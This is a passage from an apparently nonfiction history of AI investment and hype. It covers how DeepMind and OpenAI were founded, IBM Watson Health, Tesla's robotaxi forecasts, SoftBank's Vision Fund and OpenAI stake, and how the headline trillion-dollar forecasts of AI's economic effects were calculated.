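Without the meeting, Joy would probably still have written something similar. He had warned a nanotechnology conference about ethical dangers in 1989, and he changed his mind about how soon the technology would work in the summer of 1999, after talking to the physicist Brosl Hasslacher. He could easily have found Kurzweil's book himself. A mailing-list member who signed as phoenix (1999) heard Kurzweil promote it at a San Francisco bookshop in January 1999. But Joy might have left out the robots, a familiar idea that he had never taken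 seriously until the conversation made it credible to him. The idea then became news because of his position at Sun.

### The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

The Singularity Summit began at Stanford in 2006. Its name refers to the point at which machines that can improve themselves rapidly become far more intelligent than people. A small non-profit, the Singularity Institute, organised the event. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who became known for warning about AI. One of the institute's funders was Peter Thiel, an investor who had made his first fortune with the payment company PayPal. Thiel, by contrast, told the 2009 Summit that he was most afraid of the singularity taking too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

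Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. He was 34, a Londoner who had been a chess prodigy, designed video games, founded and closed a games company, and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience. His talk was titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". He said earlier researchers had tried either to write down all the rules of thought or to copy the brain's wiring. He proposed copying the brain's general methods, such as learning by replaying the day's experiences during sleep. The name DeepMind appeared on his first slide, in its first public use, before the company was formally founded in November.

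According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was an "alibi" for a minute with Thiel. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. Hassabis declined to be interviewed but later confirmed the planning. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, quote him as saying that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and that chess was to be his "unique hook". They met at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, which had a chessboard in the living room. According to Business Insider, Hassabis talked about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths but count as equal in value. Thiel agreed to see him and his co-founders, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day.

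Metz and colleagues say that Yudkowsky provided the introduction Hassabis needed to get that far. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg first introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky then introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. The accounts are consistent but not fully independent. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and founders have reason to polish the story of their first investment.

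Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Few other investors were likely to do so in 2010, when most regarded AI as a failed field. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an investment blog, argues that the venture capitalists who said no made a sensible decision at the time. The idea's unpopularity was part of its appeal to Thiel. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's biography, reports that Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

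The Summit's 2010 programme also included talks on using AI to fight ageing and on replacing human bodies. There is no well-known account of how those speakers looked for money that weekend, so the DeepMind story is not evidence of how often such trips succeed.

### Musk, Page and the sale to Google

About two years later Hassabis met Elon Musk at another conference, this one organised by Thiel's investment fund. Musk showed him around his rocket company, SpaceX, and said over lunch that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed more than 80 people, write that Musk was speechless and soon invested. Thiel told much the same story in an interview that New Savanna (2025) reproduces, but he called his version "rough" and does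 not seem to have been at the lunch.

Musk then boasted of his investment to Larry Page, the co-founder and chief executive of Google, and the *Book review* treats this as a possible reason for Google's interest. Metz and colleagues say instead that DeepMind won Page over by demonstrating a program that had taught itself to play old Atari video games. Both accounts may be true.

Accounts differ on why Hassabis sold DeepMind. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash, while the *Book review* describes uncomfortable shortages and a founder tired of raising money. Metz and colleagues stress competition for researchers. In 2012 Google had paid $44 million to hire the professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, in an auction that DeepMind had entered and quickly left. None of the three accounts has much to do with the Summit. Facebook offered the founders more than Google did, but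 would not accept their conditions, which included a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson, or $650 million, according to Metz and colleagues.

Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%. At that rate, Thiel's £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, would have grown 51-fold to roughly $115 million. Such a gain would also have given Thiel, who paid for conferences about superhuman machines, a good reason to keep attending them.

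### OpenAI and an insult

Musk told a jury in Oakland in April 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. He said Page replied that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of this insult. He wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant a non-profit that published its work. He was testifying under oath, but he was also suing OpenAI for abandoning that purpose, so it helped his case if the purpose had been his. Fortune also noted how much of his story depended on a single word.

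Metz and colleagues date the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where some of the guests gathered to listen. If they are right, the quarrel cannot have started the project, because Sam Altman had already proposed it to Musk by email on 25 May 2015. Altman asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment company he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that nobody could stop the development of AI and that "someone other than Google" should get there first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the email, which is in the court record. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel in 2013. If it happened then, it could have made Musk readier to say yes, but the proposal would still have come from Altman.

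The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reports that Altman sent Musk a plan for a small group of researchers under a five-person board that would include both of them, and that Musk agreed. On 14 August Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's new ethics board at SpaceX. Mallaby writes that Hassabis later felt that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them against him. Musk also dined with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley. Altman and Musk discussed the legal form of the non-profit in November, in emails that OpenAI has published, and announced the non-profit in December.

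Musk had promised $1 billion and testified that he gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, without having to decide whose idea the company was. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) covers the trial day by day.

### What the meetings changed

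Hassabis could have reached Thiel without giving a lecture, since Legg and his partners already had a connection to Yudkowsky, who knew Thiel and could have introduced them by email. But they were strangers from London with no product, and hardly any other investor in 2010 both believed in AGI and had money to risk on it. Without the Summit, DeepMind would probably have started smaller, or waited until 2012 or 2013, when the large technology companies began to compete for the same researchers. By then, Hassabis might have joined one of those companies as an employee, with no power to set conditions.

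The link to OpenAI is much weaker. OpenAI owes its existence to the Summit only if DeepMind would not have become important in time without the Summit, and nobody would have founded OpenAI by 2015 without DeepMind. Even odds on each would make the chance one in four. The odds of the second seem less than even, because Google had also hired Hinton and Altman's email was about Google. The best reason to put them higher is that Musk, whose name and promised money helped to launch the lab, apparently had not thought about hostile machines until Hassabis mentioned them at lunch.

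Meeting in person helped Kurzweil and Hassabis get a hearing for arguments they could have put in a letter. Thiel must have received far more proposals than he could read, most of them probably from people who knew little about AGI. The Summit he paid for brought together people who had already thought about the subject, and its host could tell him which of them to take seriously. Joy might have thrown away a stranger's letter about conscious robots, but in the bar he watched Kurzweil answer a hostile philosopher, and he left with the manuscript. Thiel had also given talks on the subject, so unlike most of Webmind's backers, he could judge the idea for himself.

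Such meetings work best for people who are already close to a deal. In 2018, when Musk had left OpenAI and the lab needed money, Altman ran into Satya Nadella of Microsoft at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho. Microsoft invested a year later, but the two companies were already working together, and Altman knew Microsoft's chief technology officer.

The introductions also depended on a friendship between Yudkowsky and Thiel that has since ended. For a few years one conference served both Yudkowsky, who wanted to make AI safe, and Thiel, who wanted it to arrive sooner. In September 2025 Thiel told an audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and he gave Yudkowsky as one of two examples, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

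## How did deep learning become an investment story?

The Atari-playing program that impressed Larry Page used deep learning, which trains neural networks like the one in HNC's fraud detector, but on a far larger scale. Engineers connect many layers of simple arithmetic units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and show the network very many examples. By 2012 researchers could find millions of labelled pictures online, and graphics chips made for video games were fast enough to train large networks on them.

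### The 2012 result and the front page

ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog, with five guesses for each photograph. In autumn 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the best rival. The three had trained their network for less than a week on two graphics cards. Most of their methods were old, so the result suggested that accuracy would keep improving with more data and computing power, both of which could be bought.

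The error rate kept falling. *The State of AI 2019*, a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures, includes a chart in which machines overtake people in the mid-2010s. The human score came mainly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who sorted about 1,500 of the photographs himself and later ran AI at Tesla.

Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, argues that a promise about technology attracts partners only if they can see a link to what researchers can already do. Otherwise they dismiss it as the daydream of a few "technology freaks". The ImageNet results provided such a link, because investors who could not judge a neural network could still understand that a 15% error rate was better than 26%. Hirsch-Kreinsen studied Germany, using documents and 19 interviews, and found a boom that relied on deep learning but promised mostly better factories.

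On 24 November 2012 the New York Times ran John Markoff's "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs" on its front page. Markoff reported striking gains in recognising images and speech and in finding molecules for new drugs. He described a lecture in Tianjin at which Microsoft's software turned the speaker's English into spoken Mandarin. He also noted that the AI companies of the 1980s had collapsed.

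Google won the auction for Hinton and his students about two weeks later, but Markoff's article probably had little influence on the result. The Chinese search company Baidu had already offered Hinton millions, and the other bidders employed people who followed the contest. The article was news mainly to executives and investors outside the field.

Companies and investors then put large sums into AI. Facebook hired the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind a month later. MMC Ventures reports that venture capital for young AI companies grew 15-fold worldwide in five years. In Europe, one in 50 new start-ups was an AI company in 2013, and one in 12 by 2018. But companies had been moving into the field before the front-page story. The share of AI research papers with a corporate author rose from about 2% in 2006 to nearly 40% in 2014, according to a count by The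 Economist cited by MMC Ventures.

MMC Ventures described a "virtuous cycle" in which progress attracts investment and investment speeds up progress. It counted seven "false dawns" since the 1950s and concluded that AI had come of age. The firm had put half the money it invested in the previous two years into AI companies, so it had a stake in that conclusion.

### Watson goes to hospital

IBM reached a mass audience before Hinton's team did. In February 2011 its Watson computer beat the two best players of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. About 15 million people watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. Watson searched a large store of text, drew up possible answers and scored them by many different methods. It did not rely on deep learning. IBM was now happy to present Watson as intelligent, though it preferred the term "cognitive computing".

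IBM chose medicine as Watson's next application. Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson* said that Watson's abilities might "revolutionize the delivery of healthcare worldwide". Its main example was a system to advise cancer doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. IBM's advertisements featured Serena Williams and Bob Dylan, and an IBM salesperson claimed that Watson could identify "even new approaches" to treating cancer.

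IBM opened a Watson Health division in early 2015 and spent $4 billion buying companies for it, according to HIStalk's *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022). The largest were Truven Health Analytics ($2.6 billion) and Merge Healthcare ($1 billion). IBM expected health care to become a $200 billion market within several years. By 2017, the division employed 7,000 people.

That year reporters from the health news site STAT examined Watson for Oncology, the main product. Their investigation, reprinted in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, explains that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, decided what Watson would recommend. Watson also looked up medical papers, but these only supplied background. After nearly six years the doctors and engineers had covered seven types of cancer. Hospitals paid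 $200 to $1,000 per patient.

The reporters sat in on a training session about bladder cancer. Watson shows its preferred treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. The doctors had to pick colours for patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, with little evidence for any choice. These cases had no known correct answer, unlike Jeopardy! questions, and Watson learned the New York doctors' preferences rather than learning from which patients lived longer.

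This limits what the published research could show. Most studies measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries and about 33% in an unpublished Danish study, after which the hospital decided not to buy Watson. High agreement means that the local doctors think like those in New York, not that patients do better, and IBM had run no clinical trial to find out whether they did. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, answered that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either, but the benefit of a parachute is obvious and Watson's was not. At a Florida hospital that the reporters visited, Watson recommended a chemotherapy the doctors had already chosen. But some doctors in India and Southeast Asia told STAT that it saved them time and helped more patients get good care.

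MD Anderson gave up its own Watson project after more than three years and $60 million. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations and errors, was much harder than anyone had thought. A larger obstacle was that even 10,000 people with lung cancer were too few to show which small groups respond to which drug.

Darrow (2017) wrote in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* that Watson had produced a great many headlines but its effect on profit was unclear. IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, which gave the company a strong reason to sell Watson before it was ready.

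In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not publish the price, but ITPro's *IBM to sell off Watson Health assets* cites a Bloomberg report of more than $1 billion. If the price was close to that, IBM recovered roughly a quarter of what it had paid for the division's acquisitions, not counting the wages of thousands of staff. The analyst Dan Olds told AIwire (2022) that the division had passed $1 billion in revenue, partly through acquisitions, but had never made a profit. Francisco Partners wanted the data and imaging software, which had been valuable before IBM added the Watson name.

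### Start-ups without AI

By 2019 the label "AI", which founders had avoided in the 1990s, helped attract money. Researchers at MMC Ventures individually reviewed 2,830 "purported" AI start-ups in 13 European countries and found evidence at 1,580 of them that AI was important to what the company offered.

MMC Ventures found evidence of AI in 1,580 of 2,830 European start-ups and presented that total as good news. Reporters focused on the rest. The Irish Times' *Many of Europe’s artificial intelligence start-ups have no AI*, a story from the Financial Times, opened by saying that two-fifths of the start-ups did not use any AI in their products. Barclays (2019), which was MMC Ventures' partner on the report, wrote more cautiously that 40% showed "little evidence of AI". The 40% figure comes from MMC Ventures rounding the share with evidence of AI to "approximately 60%". That share was actually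 56%, so 44% lacked such evidence.

The researchers relied on public information and interviews with executives, and did not inspect any company's code. They would have missed a company that used AI without disclosing it, and could have counted one that only described it convincingly. They also set a fairly high bar by requiring that the AI matter to the product.

HEC Paris, a French business school, points out that many of these companies did not advertise themselves as AI companies and that other websites had classified them that way. So the survey does not show that 40% of founders were lying. Some cases do look like exaggeration. Skyscape, a London company that looked for unused space on rooftops, wrote on its website that it "uses AI to analyse rooftops", but its chief executive told the Financial Times that it was still gathering the data it needed to start.

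Founders had a reason to accept the AI label even when they had not asked for it. The median funding round for an AI start-up in 2018 was about 15% larger than for other software start-ups. MMC Ventures attributed some of the difference to real costs, such as scarce specialists and longer development, and some to investors competing for too few companies. Its comparison does not separate companies that used AI from those that only had the label, so it does not show how much the label alone increased funding. Ophelia Brown of the venture firm Blossom Capital said that investors were responsible for checking claims about AI and that many firms could not do it. Regulators began to punish false claims only several years later.

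### Tesla's Autonomy Day

On 22 April 2019 Tesla, the electric car company, invited investors to its headquarters in California to hear about self-driving. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had been making forecasts about it for years. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, a timeline of them, includes an earnings call in February 2018 on which he said that a car could probably drive itself across America in "three months, six months at the outside", but the drive had not happened by the 2019 event.

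Musk described a business in which Tesla owners would send their cars out to work as driverless taxis and Tesla would keep 20% to 30% of the fares. The company estimated a gross profit of $30,000 a year per car. Musk said he felt "very confident" in predicting that "there will be autonomous robotaxis from Tesla next year", though regulators would not allow them everywhere. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes him as saying "We will have more than one million robotaxis on the road" and "A year from now, we'll have over a million cars with full self-driving". When someone asked about the figures on one of his slides, he replied, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there."

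Read plainly, Musk's 2019 forecast of a million working robotaxis by mid-2020 was wrong, because Tesla had none by that date. Fortune (2019) understood him to expect more than a million cars with the necessary equipment, ready for Tesla to switch on the software. Tesla had built about a million cars by then, so the number was reasonable on that reading, but the equipment was not enough. In January 2025, Musk told investors that owners who had paid for full self-driving would need a newer computer than the one he had presented in 2019.

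Tesla's shares fell 3.9% that day, to $262.75. Fortune took this as a sign of doubt, but the evidence is weak because a video of a parked Tesla catching fire in Shanghai was also in the news. Two days later the company reported a quarterly loss of $702 million, and its cash had fallen by more than a third in three months. On 2 May it announced a sale of new shares and of bonds that holders could exchange for shares. The sale raised about $2.7 billion, with the shares priced at $243. CNBC reported that Musk told the buyers on a call that self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company.

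The timing suggests that he wanted investors to have robotaxis in mind when he asked for money. It is harder to tell whether this worked. Investors paid 7.5% less per share than the price on Autonomy Day, and they could have bought because they liked the cars. Tesla did pass $500 billion in market value in November 2020, when it had no robotaxis, during a steep rise in technology shares and after several profitable quarters.

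In April 2025 Musk set a much smaller goal of 10 to 20 cars in Austin, Texas, that June (Mathews, 2025). Tesla met it, with an employee in each car. In August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without employees in the cars, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Two weeks later Tesla announced a total of a million unsupervised miles, which had risen sharply in six weeks (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

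On 2 December 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven over 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether this included supervised or test miles. The fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida. Nine million miles in three months would be about 77 miles a day per car for 1,300 cars, which a taxi can easily drive, so the 10 million miles could all be unsupervised.

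Tesla's fleet is therefore about 0.13% of the size Musk forecast for 2020. Its main rival is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and had driven over 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026. Waymo's cars use detailed maps of each city and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. On Autonomy Day Musk had called lidar "a fool's errand". Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, the year of Musk's forecast. In October 2026 Musk declared victory after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, but Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationwide.

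In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, and one of its targets is the number he gave in 2019, a million robotaxis in operation. He could miss it then at no cost to himself, but a great deal of his money now depends on it. This is Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle with a long delay.

### Masayoshi Son and the Vision Fund

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese telephone and investment group SoftBank, made his name with an early stake in the Chinese online shop Alibaba. In February 2017 he told the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms conference in Barcelona, that within 30 years a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 and people would have chips in their shoes that were smarter than they were. He said this was why he was in a hurry to raise money and invest it.

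An IQ of 10,000 has no clear meaning. IQ tests compare people with one another, with an average of 100, and about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of it. A score of 10,000 would be 660 15-point steps above the average, while the cleverest of eight billion people would be a little over six steps above it. No test could confirm or refute Son's forecast, though his audience could tell from it that he expected something enormous.

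Three months later SoftBank announced that its Vision Fund had raised $93 billion, more than all American venture capital firms had invested in 2016. The total eventually approached $100 billion. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund promised $45 billion, which Son later joked he had got in 45 minutes from Mohammed bin Salman, then the kingdom's deputy crown prince. They spoke in 2016, before the speech in Barcelona, so Son's public speeches cannot have brought in the largest investor, although he presumably made a similar case in private.

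Son described the fund as a bet on AI, but much of its money went to companies such as Uber and the office rental firm WeWork, which used software to match customers with cars or desks. Few of these companies did anything to bring superintelligence closer. The fund lost about $18 billion in the year to March 2020, after WeWork failed to go public. Son had been right in his speeches about the importance of AI chips, but the fund sold its stake of nearly 5% in the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2019, too early to benefit fully.

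Son's forecasts grew bolder after ChatGPT. In June 2024 he told shareholders that machines 10,000 times as clever as people would arrive within ten years, and in October he told an investor conference in Riyadh that building them would take about $9 trillion. In January 2025 he stood beside Sam Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. On 24 June 2026 he told SoftBank's shareholders that the group would turn entirely to infrastructure for the age of superintelligence, centred on OpenAI and the chip designer Arm, according to *孙正义豪赌AI！宣布全面转向“ASI时代”基础设施* (2026) in the Chinese outlet 财闻.

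This time Son concentrated his money. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports that SoftBank added $30 billion to its OpenAI investment in 2026, in three equal payments through its second Vision Fund, bringing its total to $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13%. The finance columnist 小账本大生活 (2026), in *孙正义人生最后一场豪赌，OpenAI能让他再封神吗？*, calculates that this total is 4.5 times what Son put into WeWork. SoftBank also bought Ampere, which designs chips, and DigitalBridge, which invests in data centres. To help pay for these investments, it sold a new Nvidia holding for $5.83 billion in October 2025, a sale Son said he made in tears.

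SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion in November 2026, a paper gain of $35 billion. According to *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral* (Singh, 2026), that value supports SoftBank's profits and its ability to borrow, including a $10 billion loan whose safeguards depend on the OpenAI shares. SoftBank has also committed billions to data centres that it expects OpenAI to use. If OpenAI's value fell, SoftBank could borrow less at a time when its customer was in trouble.

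SoftBank reported a loss of 1.12 trillion yen, about $7.1 billion, for the three months to September 2026, when analysts had expected a profit, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). On 18 November, Son told an audience in Tokyo that AI was only beginning and that people who called it a bubble were missing the point. He said his regret about the crash of 2000 was that SoftBank had run out of money to invest. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026) reported that SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.58% two days later, as technology shares dropped across Asia.

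### What came true later, and how

In 2012, Markoff reported on a demonstration of machine translation of speech. By the end of the decade, speech translation was an ordinary feature of phones. Engineers achieved this with the method that had won ImageNet, using larger networks and more examples.

Large companies adopted AI more slowly than investors had been told to expect. In 2019, one in seven had adopted it, and MMC Ventures expected two-thirds to have live projects within 24 months. It based this forecast on a survey by the research firm Gartner that asked technology chiefs about their plans. In a similar survey by the consultancy McKinsey, the share of companies using AI in at least one part of the business was 56% in 2021 and first exceeded two-thirds in early 2024, after ChatGPT had given office workers an AI tool they could use without a specialist.

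Language models have also delivered part of what IBM advertised. Researchers trained networks on enormous amounts of general text and then adjusted them for medicine, instead of having doctors enter their preferences one cancer at a time. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2 correctly answered 86.5% of a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Such questions have known answers, as those on Jeopardy! do, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle patients like the ones in the bladder cancer session. But anyone with a phone can now ask a well-informed program for a second opinion, which is close to IBM's main promise. Hinton had made his own medical forecast in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists.

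Few investors in the 2010s were betting on programs that continued a piece of text. Sutskever, who had helped build the 2012 network, pursued the idea at OpenAI while Son was investing in taxi and office companies. But almost four years before ChatGPT, MMC Ventures told investors that "generative AI will reshape media and society", in the same report that newspapers quoted for its 40% figure.

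## How are the trillion-dollar forecasts for AI made?

Newspapers reported MMC Ventures' 40% figure without its caveats, and reporters, founders and conference speakers have done the same with some much larger numbers. The best known are PwC's $15.7 trillion by 2030, Goldman Sachs's 7% of world output with 300 million jobs exposed, and McKinsey's $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year.

Some trillion-dollar forecasts for AI measure the size of the market, and others measure gains in productivity. A market-size forecast adds up what customers will pay for AI. Gartner, for example, forecast in January 2026 that worldwide spending on AI would reach $2.5 trillion that year, including servers and other infrastructure. A productivity forecast estimates how much the use of AI could add to gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of a country or the world. This can be far larger than the market.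 PwC's report quoted a market forecast of almost $50 billion by 2020, while its own estimate of the gain in GDP was about 300 times as large.

### PwC's $15.7 trillion

PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, released its forecast in June 2017 at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. The Forum's website announced it in Chainey (2017), *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*. PwC's later technical report, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), puts the figure at "up to" $15.7 trillion and explains the method.

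PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer scored nearly 300 possible uses of AI by how far they would improve products, tailor them to customers or save customers time. PwC's economists also estimated how much AI raises output per worker. No statistics on the use of AI existed, so they used the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery from 1997 to 2015 as a stand-in, and measured how productivity had changed as that stock grew. They put both sets of results into a model of the world economy. In the model, world output in 2030 was about $114 trillion without new AI and up to 14% higher with it.

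The productivity estimate depends on AI working like the computers and machines of the previous two decades. In China, a 1% rise in the stock of this equipment per worker went with a 0.94% rise in productivity, compared with 0.21% in Northern Europe. PwC allowed for education, research spending and each industry's trend, but China was changing in many other ways. Its high figure is the main reason for the country's 26% GDP gain in the model. PwC also kept estimates that it could not statistically distinguish from zero and raised the negative ones to zero. The negative estimates were small, but raising them can only increase the total.

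More than half of the 2030 gain, $9.1 trillion, comes from consumers. In the model, better products attract buyers, higher profits attract new companies, and competition lowers prices so that people buy more. This part of the estimate depends largely on the scores that experts gave to the uses of AI. PwC tested slower adoption, which cut the total to $11.2 trillion, and a smaller benefit from product quality, which cut it to $15.2 trillion. None of its three main tests replaced the stand-in for AI, so the uncertainty is wider than these results show. The total could also be too low, because PwC left out technologies that nobody had conceived by 2017 and assumed no adoption in India.

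PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* warns that the figure is the effect of AI alone and may not show up in growth statistics, so nobody will be able to check it in 2030 by looking at world GDP. Other estimates at the time varied widely. The report mentions a study funded by Facebook that put the total effect at less than $3 trillion over ten years, and one by the consultancy Accenture in which AI raised annual American growth from 2.6% to 4.6% by 2035.

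PwC writes that it uses the research to help its clients, who pay it for advice on adopting AI. Its newer forecast, from 2025, is that AI could add up to 15 percentage points to world GDP by 2035, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption May Boost Global GDP by 15 Percentage Points by 2035*. PwC's *Value in motion* explains that experts wrote scenarios for this forecast in workshops, and economists then chose high, medium or low inputs to suit each one. The gain is only about one point in the least cooperative scenario, but the headline gives only the best case.

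### Goldman's 300 million jobs

On 26 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used O\*NET, a database of the tasks in more than 900 American occupations. They judged that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could do work in 13 of the database's 39 kinds of activity, such as processing information or scheduling. O\*NET grades tasks by difficulty from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They excluded occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work.

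By Goldman Sachs's count, AI could do about a quarter of American work, with shares ranging from 46% in office support to 6% in construction. Goldman extended the estimate to the world and got the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs "exposed" to automation. If AI can do a quarter of the work of four people, that counts as one job, although all four may stay employed. Goldman assumed that AI would replace workers only where it could do at least half of their tasks, and those workers made up 7% of American employment. SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) told readers that AI would automate about 300 million jobs over the next decade.

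To turn their task estimates into a dollar figure, the economists added up the labour costs saved, the higher output of workers who keep their jobs and the output of displaced workers who find new ones. They estimated that American productivity would grow 1.5 percentage points faster each year for ten years, and world productivity 1.4 points faster. They put the resulting rise in yearly world GDP at 7%, or almost $7 trillion. But an extra 1.4 points a year compounds to about 15% over ten years, and the report does not explain why its total is about half that.

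The forecast depends most on the difficulty of the tasks AI is assumed to handle. If AI could manage only level 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the American gain would fall from 1.5 points a year to 0.3. At level 6 it would be 2.9. The ten years of gains also begin only when about half of businesses have adopted AI, a level that the electric motor and the personal computer took around 20 years to reach. Goldman at first considered these estimates too uncertain to include in its regular growth forecasts. When it did include AI, it predicted a smaller effect. Its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 points to American growth by 2034.

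### McKinsey's 63 uses

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, listed 63 ways companies might use the technology, such as writing personalised marketing emails. The consultancy estimated how much each use would cut costs or raise revenue, then applied the results across industries to get $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, the figure most headlines repeat. It also estimated how much time generative AI could save across more than 2,100 work activities in some 850 occupations. Adding the value of that time, and removing the overlap, brought the total to between $6.1 trillion and $7.9 trillion a year.

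Both totals assume that companies put all of these uses into practice, and neither has a date. McKinsey's scenarios have machines doing half of today's work activities at some point between 2030 and 2060. McKinsey's "economic value" also isn't the same as GDP. If better advertising wins a customer from a competitor, one company's revenue rises while the world's output may not change.

McKinsey reported that generative AI would add 15% to 40% to the value of older AI, which it put at $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion. The range is wide because McKinsey divided its lowest estimate for generative AI by its highest for older AI, and its highest for generative AI by its lowest for older AI. Dividing low by low or high by high gives about 25%.

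The 63 uses are also projects for which a client might hire McKinsey. In November 2025 the firm estimated that AI agents and robots could be worth about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States alone by 2030 if companies redesigned their work around them, which McKinsey also sells help with.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a far smaller number in 2024 using Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. For example, if haircuts were 2% of the economy and became 10% cheaper to provide, productivity would rise by 0.2%.

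Acemoglu explained his inputs in an interview that Nathan and Grimberg (2024) published in *Gen AI*, an issue of a Goldman research series. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, according to a study by Eloundou and colleagues. A study of computer vision, in which machines interpret images, suggested that companies could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments found that AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%. The gain in productivity is then

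0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

Acemoglu lowered his estimate of the productivity gain from AI to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn, and he estimated that GDP would rise by about 0.9%. Some writers still quote productivity gains of 0.71% and 0.55%, which come from his April 2024 draft.

The table keeps his method and changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

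| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Companies automate half of the exposed tasks | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Companies automate all of the exposed tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
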